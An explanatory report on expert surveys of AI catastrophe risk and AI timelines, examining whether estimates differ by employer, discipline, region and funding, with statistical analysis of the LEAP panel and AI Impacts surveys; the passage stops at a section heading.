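# How AI risk estimates vary with employer, discipline and funding source

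## The groups, the questions and three possible explanations

People who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and when it will match human abilities. Their answers cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Some studies find that estimates vary a great deal with a person's employer, discipline or source of funding, while others find almost no such pattern. Governments and charities turn to these people for advice, and how they should interpret a difference between two professions depends on whether one profession knows more or an employer rewards optimism.

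### Who belongs to which group

Most of the research compares some or all of five groups. Frontier-lab staff work at the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other machine-learning researchers work on the same technology in universities or at other companies. Economists are included because they study how new technology affects output and jobs. Safety researchers work mainly on reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI, and many are funded by charitable grants.

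Superforecasters are people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) applies the label to anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their track record is mostly on geopolitical events, and few of them specialize in AI.

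The groups overlap. A safety researcher may work at a frontier lab, and a professor may hold a grant from one. Murphy and colleagues met this problem when recruiting LEAP, a panel that answers regular surveys about AI. They found some members through highly cited computer science papers, then learned that these people now worked at a leading lab and counted them as industry. The panel's industry members have a median of 9,100 academic citations (where data exist), against 7,100 for its computer scientists, so many people in the industry category have publication records like a professor's. Field asked 111 respondents to pick the one description that best fitted their current work: academic research, industry or AI safety. A safety researcher employed by a company therefore had to choose between industry and safety. Only about 9% chose safety, roughly ten people, and most of them came from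 a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

"Domain expert" is an even looser label. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) compared superforecasters with people who had specialist knowledge of threats to humanity. About 42% of these experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, and it has long treated AI as a major risk. Comparing the experts with the superforecasters therefore also means, in part, comparing people inside and outside this movement.

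### What a catastrophe estimate measures

A catastrophe estimate is the probability that a person assigns to a very bad outcome caused by AI. People informally call it "p(doom)", a term that doesn't specify the outcome or the deadline, though both affect the estimate.

Extinction means that humans die out. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over the future and cannot regain it, though billions may still be alive and perhaps even comfortable. The death of 10% of humanity within five years would mean roughly 800 million deaths, after which the survivors might recover completely. A sudden extinction would meet all three definitions, while disempowerment without mass death, or mass death followed by recovery, would meet only one. To be consistent, a person must give "extinction or disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone by the same date. But disempowerment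 could be more or less likely than the death of 10% of humanity, because neither implies the other.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects simply equating the broader term "existential catastrophe" with human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably go extinct at some point. The usual definition, which the review *Extinction of the human species* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers premature extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irrecoverable collapse. The same review notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

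Surveys have differed widely in whom they asked and what they asked about. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT and runs LEAP, brought 22 people together in 2023 to debate their disagreements, and described the exercise in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In 2026 it asked the LEAP panel about a far milder event and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

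| Survey | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 |
| XPT, extinction | Human population falls below 5,000 | 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None in two versions, 100 years in a third |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years (under a million people, or world output under $1 trillion a year) | Begins before 2100 |
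| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 |

The gap between two groups' estimates can be large or nearly disappear depending on which event they are asked about. In the 2023 exercise, the "concerned" participants gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptics" gave 0.12%. The same people gave 40% and 30% when asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Both the event and the period changed, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap more. The organisers had also recruited people because they disagreed, so this is a comparison of opinions more than of professions. For the mild event of 2026, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts, 70% against 62%, which reversed the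 usual order.

Wording affects estimates even when the event described barely changes. Grace and colleagues asked random subsets of respondents different versions of their question. One version asked about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and another asked about this happening through human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates fell steeply when people first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but a difference of a few percentage points between two separate surveys is still not good evidence of a difference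 between two professions.

### What a timeline measures

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, but each survey defines it differently. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same world. Answers also vary with the format of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

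Some published dates are also conditional. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel considered an AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, *if* that happens, 2050 as the median year. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of its happening by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). To compare that person with a respondent who names the year by which the chance reaches 50%, one needs the later year by which the person's overall probability reaches 50%.

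### Medians and means

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the last person answers 20% instead, the mean drops to 7.6% but the median is still 5%.

Catastrophe estimates tend to be lopsided, because nobody can answer below zero and a minority answers very high. On the main question in Grace and colleagues' survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few alarmed people can therefore produce a large gap between two groups' means. Two groups can also differ when their medians are equal, especially because people like round numbers. Both may have a median of 5%, for example, even though far more members of one answer 30% or above.

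### The gap as a sum

Suppose that the mean answers of two groups differ. Each person's answer has a history. It starts from the belief that the person held before joining the group (*B*). Things learned since have changed that belief by some amount (*L*), and incentives may have changed it by another (*I*). The person may then state something other than the resulting belief (*S*). Finally, the people who reply to a survey may differ on average from the whole group (*N*). Writing Δ for the difference between the two groups' averages:

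**observed gap = ΔB + ΔL + ΔI + ΔS + ΔN**

The sum is exact for means but not for medians. A single survey measures only the left-hand side, leaving five unknowns on the right, some of which may be negative. If lab employees arrived with catastrophe estimates 8 points higher than those of academics, and owning company shares then lowered their estimates by 8 points, a survey would find no gap even though selection and money had both had large effects.

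Researchers can measure part of the *N* term. Of the experts whom Murphy and colleagues invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, but 28% of those who responded did. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Giving the over-represented people less weight made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall results. This is partly reassuring, but weighting cannot correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who answered and those who did not. Response rates in other surveys were low enough for such differences to matter, at 15% for Grace and colleagues, who kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and 10% for Field. In the XPT, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The most extreme case is a self-selected audience at a Harvard event, whose median was about 50% on nearly the same wording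 that had drawn 5% from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference to self-selection along with the different population, wording, answer format and date.

The *S* term is harder to estimate. Most surveys pay people for taking part, so they earn nothing extra for honesty. LEAP ties some rewards to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by reporting what they believe. In the best-known version, a forecaster who reports probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. For someone whose real belief is *q*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The method works for events that resolve soon. It cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. The XPT's organisers instead paid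 bonuses partly for predicting other participants' forecasts.

### What each explanation predicts

Prior selection would explain the gap through *B*, domain knowledge through *L*, and incentives through *I* and *S*. All three can apply to the same people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, describes the leaders of AI companies as selected to be bullish on AI, able to see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and helped by hype when they raise money. Their short timelines fit all three explanations, so the timelines alone are not enough to determine which of them apply.

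If prior selection is the cause, the gap exists before anyone is hired. Students who will later join a safety organisation should already differ from classmates who will not, and recruits in their first week should differ from outsiders about as much as veterans do. Data from a single date rarely allow this check. Among Grace and colleagues' respondents, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may raise the estimate, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may also think about it a lot because they were already worried. Field's finding that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts is ambiguous in the same way.

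The knowledge explanation is right only if two things are true. First, exposure to the relevant facts or arguments must change the estimates of people who did not choose to be exposed. Testing this requires random assignment or something close to it. Inside information allows another test. If lab staff differ from outsiders because they have seen unreleased models, outsiders' estimates should move towards theirs once the models are public. Second, better-informed people must be more accurate, since persuasive falsehoods also change estimates. This is harder to establish. Forecasters can be scored on questions that resolve within a year or two, but skill at those may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. 80,000 Hours sees this weakness in all the forecasting groups it reviews.

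Influence from colleagues can reflect either knowledge or incentives. In the 2023 exercise, one of the most informative signs for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. A person may follow trusted colleagues because those colleagues have probably learned something, which belongs in *L*, or to stay in good standing with them, which belongs in *I*. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the first explanation is more likely but could not separate the two.

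Only the incentive explanation predicts that estimates will change when pay changes and nothing else does, such as when shares vest or a grant runs out. Anyone testing it has to predict the direction of the change in advance, because the same employer can give people reasons to raise or lower their estimates. A company raising money gains from short timelines. It may prefer low catastrophe estimates if it fears regulation, or high ones if danger makes the product sound powerful. Comparing anonymous answers with public ones helps to separate what people believe from what they say. The two should differ if pay affects only what people are willing to say, and match if it has changed what they believe.

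An employee who leaves a lab and then publishes a higher catastrophe estimate may have left because the estimate had already risen, so resignations are not a clean test of whether employers influence estimates. To establish the order of events, researchers need the same person's answers from before and after the resignation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. A panel that also recorded every change of employer and every grant could show whether members' estimates changed before or after their jobs or funding did.

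## What happens when every group answers the same questions

When two surveys ask different questions, a gap between their results may come entirely from the wording. LEAP avoids this problem by asking every group the same questions in the same few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel roughly once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues reported on the first three rounds, or "waves", in November 2025, and found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made much the same forecasts. There may therefore be little difference between these professions to explain, at least on the subjects LEAP covered.

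### How LEAP works

The organisers looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They found computer scientists mainly through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and economists through citations and a standing panel of prominent US economists. From industry, they approached contributors to leading language models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. Policy researchers came from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public completed at least one of the first three waves.

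| Category | People in the sampling pool | Of whom took part | Share | Panel members, by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |

Safety researchers have no category of their own. Some are in the policy category, which includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Others may be in any of the remaining three, so the results by category can't show whether safety researchers differ from everyone else.

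Each wave has five or six questions. One asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Panelists gave three forecasts for each year: a median, a low figure with a 25% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 25% chance of being too low. The organisers wrote down in advance that they would settle the answer from the companies' financial reports or, failing that, with the help of at least three outside experts. Everyone saw the same background information, including an estimate that driverless cars provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024.

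Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The organisers score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the squared penalty described earlier. For a forecast of the 75th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is three times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by giving the value they believe the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that big prizes for the top performers could still tempt people into extreme forecasts, since an extreme forecast that comes true scores better than a sensible one.

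These prizes give company employees who talk up AI in public a reason to be more candid on the survey, but they can't correct bias in what they sincerely believe. Agreement between industry staff and academics on LEAP could mean that company optimism is mostly insincere, or that it was never common among ordinary staff.

### Thirty-two differences out of 408

To compare the categories, Murphy and colleagues used the 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Most covered several dates or percentiles, which produced 68 forecasts. Comparing every pair of the four categories on each forecast gave 408 comparisons (68 forecasts × 6 pairs). They ran a Mann-Whitney test on each, which ranks all the answers from two groups together and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher. They counted a difference as statistically significant if chance alone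 would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant. If the categories had identical views, about 20 (5%) would be significant by chance. Murphy and colleagues concluded there were "no discernible differences between forecasts from different groups of experts". They said this raised questions about the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI progress and company employees are optimistic about it.

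Chance could produce 32 significant results where about 20 are expected, because the 408 tests are far from independent. The same people answer every question in a wave, and someone with a high median forecast for driverless cars will usually have a high 75th percentile too. If a few unusually sceptical economists happened to join, they would affect dozens of comparisons at once. If the tests were independent, the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of about 4.4, and a count of 32 or more would come up only about once in a hundred tries, which would suggest some real differences. But if, as a rough illustration, the tests moved together in threes, the standard deviation would be about 7.6, and 32 would be unremarkable. A better check would be to shuffle the category labels among the panelists thousands of times and count the significant results each time, because shuffling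 keeps each person's answers together.

The other difficulty is that the groups are small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the smallest gap that a test at the 5% level will find 80% of the time is approximately:

**2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations**

The smallest difference the test can reliably detect between industry staff and economists is 0.52 standard deviations. In Wave 2, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts answered 30% or less and a quarter answered 81% or more, which implies a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points. The average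 answers of economists and industry staff would therefore have to differ by about 15 points for the test to detect the difference reliably. If the true gap were 8 points, the test would miss it about two times out of three.

Across the 68 forecasts, a randomly chosen expert expected more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 16 percentage points more often than the reverse. If the answers were normally distributed, that would be a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations. Murphy and colleagues could detect differences between experts and the public on 91% of the forecasts because they had over a thousand public respondents. A gap of the same size between economists and industry staff would have been statistically significant in only about a third of the tests.

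Even so, the low total is hard to reconcile with large differences between professions on most questions. If every pair of categories had differed by 0.29 standard deviations on every forecast, about 140 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. A smaller version of the popular story fits much better. If industry staff stood 0.15 standard deviations above economists on every forecast, with the other two categories halfway between, the expected number of significant results would be about 32. On the Millennium Prize question, a gap of that size is four or five percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a small difference between professions on every question, or with larger ones on a few.

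Experts disagree far more within each profession than between professions. On the Millennium Prize question, the most confident tenth of experts answered 95% or more and the least confident tenth 15% or less, though the professions as groups gave similar answers. Knowing that someone was an economist would have helped a reader very little in predicting that person's forecast.

### Who is missing from the comparison

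The industry category is a poor proxy for the staff of frontier labs. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at the five companies that Murphy and colleagues single out as leading: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Another 21 had worked on a prominent language model or were at another top AI company, which could be a maker of driverless cars. If the 20 differed from economists by one standard deviation and the other 56 did not differ, the category average would move by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which a test would usually fail to detect. Comparing the 20 directly with the 68 economists would avoid averaging them with the other 56, but with so few people, only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more would be reliably detectable.

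Only 7% of the people in the sampling pools took part, and only 3.5% of those in industry, so the results depend heavily on whether the people who joined resemble those who didn't. If the 96.5% of the industry pool who didn't take part would have answered 10 points higher on average than the 57 who did, the survey's estimate for the whole pool would be almost 10 points too low. Lab employees may have been too busy to take part, or wary of forecasting their employer's field. Murphy and colleagues also mention that several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. That is sensible in a contest with prizes, but it may remove the best-informed answers from the questions where inside knowledge would matter most.

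Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for uneven participation with raking, a standard method in opinion polling that repeatedly adjusts each respondent's weight until the weighted panel matches the original list of invitees. They matched on age, experience, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top AI lab, and gave each of the four categories equal weight. Staff of top labs were under-represented by more than half, so each of their answers had to count roughly double. The median did not change on the typical question, and the largest shift on any forecast was 0.38 standard deviations.

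If the lab engineers with the shortest timelines all ignored the invitation, raking only doubles the weight of engineers with longer timelines. Raking also did not affect the 408 comparisons, because Murphy and colleagues ran those tests on unweighted answers.

The background information may also have brought the groups closer together. An economist and an engineer who would have started from different facts read the same summary and historical figures before answering. Murphy and colleagues warn that this makes forecasts less independent. It may also remove the part of the gap between professions that comes from knowing different things.

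The comparison is good evidence about short-term expectations of AI but very weak evidence about catastrophe estimates, because none of the 14 questions asked about extinction or mass death. The questions covered progress and adoption, on subjects such as scores on mathematics problems, driverless cars, drug discovery, electricity use, private investment and AI companions. Two people can agree with the median expert's forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030 and disagree completely about whether it might later kill everyone.

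### The "rapid progress" question

Of the 14 questions, the one that came closest to asking about timelines described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The first version of the paper was misleading because it reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

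An expected share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In LEAP's case, the two numbers can differ a great deal. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and who expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, should forecast a vote share of 29% (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%). Under the same assumptions, a forecast share of 23% implies that the forecaster gives rapid progress only about an 11% chance.

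Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected the paper and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

The correction fixes the description, but we still can't tell what each respondent meant. Some probably gave probabilities and others vote shares. As titotal points out, the scenarios took up more than three pages, the organisers had confused the versions themselves, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question. The institute defended its wording by arguing that anyone can count votes, which makes the forecast scoreable, whereas nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid".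 It also argued that the mistake had little effect on the paper's main findings. That seems right for the comparison between professions, since this forecast accounts for only 6 of the 408 comparisons. But people looking for a single number on how likely experts think transformative AI is by 2030 would naturally choose this one, and it should not be used that way.

### How the forecasts changed in later waves

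In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were large. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, for example, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Medicine was the main exception to superforecasters' lower expectations. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

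In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the two groups again made similar forecasts on most questions, but neither group was accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public did.

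Wave 8, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from Wave 1 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 an event comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves:

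| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The same individuals answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the shift. It seems to fit the knowledge explanation, in which outsiders move towards specialists as new systems become public. But LEAP publishes its results, and superforecasters who saw that experts expected more may have adjusted towards them without learning anything new about AI.

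On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Wave 8 asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The experts' conditional AGI date of 2050 also comes from this wave. Panelists estimated the probability that "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" before 2100 that AGI exists, then gave the year they expected this "if such a scenario occurs". Experts and superforecasters both gave a probability of 80%, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. This three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty within each forecast. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

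Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 allows for the chance that the panel does not reach such a majority this century. This gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability passes 50% in about 2057. The result is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. The forecast date is when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after AGI arrives.

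LEAP first asked about mass death in Wave 9, in May and June 2026. The question was how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered separately for the slow and rapid scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
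|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario was specified. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

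Experts also expected rapid progress to bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in Wave 10 (June and July 2026), the median expert predicted a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The institute's summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 give a single figure for all experts, so they don't show whether economists and industry staff differ more about catastrophe than they did about progress.

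The conditional answers do help show how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about timelines. The experts' median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Ignoring the moderate scenario, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and someone who gives it a 60% chance should put it at 6.8%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would give an estimate only five times as high as someone certain of slow progress. In the institute's 2023 exercise, the median estimates of the concerned and the sceptical participants differed by a factor of more than 160. The events were defined differently, but a gap that large must come mostly from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it exists.

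## Machine-learning researchers in universities and in companies

LEAP's categories differ in both discipline and employer, so a gap between university economists and engineers at AI companies, for example, wouldn't show which of the two mattered. Comparing machine-learning researchers in companies with those in universities separates the two better, because both groups have usually had similar training and publish at the same conferences. People who doubted that AI would amount to much probably never entered the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent optimists. But this selection applies to both groups, so much of its effect should cancel out in the difference between their averages.

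Grace and colleagues found that researchers in universities and in companies had the same median estimate of the risk of catastrophe, 5%. That rules out a very large gap between the two groups, though a moderate one could still exist.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers was the 2023 edition. Its median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the 1,321 people who answered the version of the question that asked about "future AI advances" and set no deadline.

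These figures are out of date, since the respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published two years after the survey, describes the results of the 2024 edition as "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used the 2023 results in April 2026.

Support for slowing AI has probably grown since 2023. In a survey that year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

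The surveys also asked how likely it was that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents in 2023 expected such machines sooner than those in 2022 did, giving them a 50% chance of existing by 2047 rather than 2060, but the median stayed the same and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

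### How large is the gap?

Grace and colleagues published comparisons by workplace for two questions, one about extinction or disempowerment and one about long-run effects. For the second, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". This table shows the medians, along with those for researchers who took their first degree in Asia or North America. It leaves out the neutral outcome, which had a median of 20% in every group.

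| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics and no less worried. Their medians were about 3 points higher for an extremely good outcome and 5 points higher for a good one. Because people tend to answer in multiples of five, a change from 25% to 30% is about the smallest possible in such a median. The difference may also be due entirely to region rather than employment, since researchers who studied in Asia were more hopeful by at least as much, and companies may employ a larger share of them. Grace and colleagues did not compare company and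 university researchers who studied in the same region, which would be needed to check this.

The equal medians of 5% are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median stays at 5% until about half the group answers 10% or more, then rises to 10%. In the three versions of the extinction question, 41%, 47% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. If 35% of academics and 49% of company researchers had answered 10% or more, both medians could still have been 5%.

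Grace and colleagues don't report the number of people in each sector or a margin of error, but their survey is big enough to measure the gap well. The three versions drew 2,637 answers. If 600 of those came from companies, the difference between the sectors in the share answering 10% or more would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. By the formula used for LEAP, a test could reliably detect a gap as small as 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for LEAP's comparison of industry staff and economists. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could do this calculation if the files record workplace.

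They checked whether several traits, including workplace, were associated with answers about when human-level AI would arrive or how good its effects would be. Most showed no statistically significant association, and the two exceptions they describe are gender and region. They don't publish separate timelines for universities and companies, so the size of any gap is unknown.

Company researchers were also less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not, and found that the share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. If 30 of every 100 non-respondents worked in industry, for example, about 18 of every 100 respondents did. Giving company answers more weight would hardly change the overall median, because the two sectors have the same median. As with LEAP, weighting also couldn't correct the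 results if non-respondents held different views. The survey invited only people who had published at one of six chosen venues in 2022, which may have excluded many staff of the leading labs.

The equal medians fit either a weak effect of employment on catastrophe estimates, or a strong one that some opposite difference happened to cancel.

### Region and seniority

Where researchers studied is more clearly associated with their timelines than where they work. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A gap that appears in three surveys is unlikely to be chance. In 2023, the 624 respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the 985 who had studied elsewhere. That difference is almost as large as the 13 years by which the whole field's forecast moved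 between 2022 and 2023, but smaller than the 17-year difference between respondents who named years and those who named probabilities.

The regional gap in catastrophe estimates is less certain. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 10% among researchers who studied in Asia and 5% among those who studied in Europe or North America. A small difference in answers could produce that gap, for example if 51% of the first group and 47% of the second answered 10% or more. On the similar question about an extremely bad outcome, the median was 5% in every region.

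Grace and colleagues don't explain the regional difference in timelines. A first degree from Asia is a poor guide to a person's current employer, since someone who studied in Beijing may now work at a Californian company or a British university. The difference could reflect what people learned as students, their general attitudes to technology or how they use probability scales. Whatever the cause, a survey that recruited its company researchers mainly from one region and its academics from another could find a gap of several years between the two groups that was unrelated to their employers.

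People in Asia were also less likely to respond, at 84% of the average rate. AI Impacts concludes that a representative sample would have expected AI sooner and given higher catastrophe estimates, which is the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect. Women were under-represented too, and generally gave less probability to both extremes, but they were only about one in ten of those invited, so this could not have changed the overall results much.

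Senior researchers may be less worried than junior ones, but the pattern depends on how one measures seniority. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was almost the same among those with at least 1,000 citations (59.0%) and those with at least 10,000 (56.3%). It fell more with experience, from 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty.

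Grace and colleagues describe the overall effect of seniority as small. They don't say how many people had twenty years' experience, and if there were only 50, the margin of error on the 48% would be about 14 points. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on timelines, but those comparisons split a few hundred people into quarters of 36 to 65, so they could have missed anything but a large difference.

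### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

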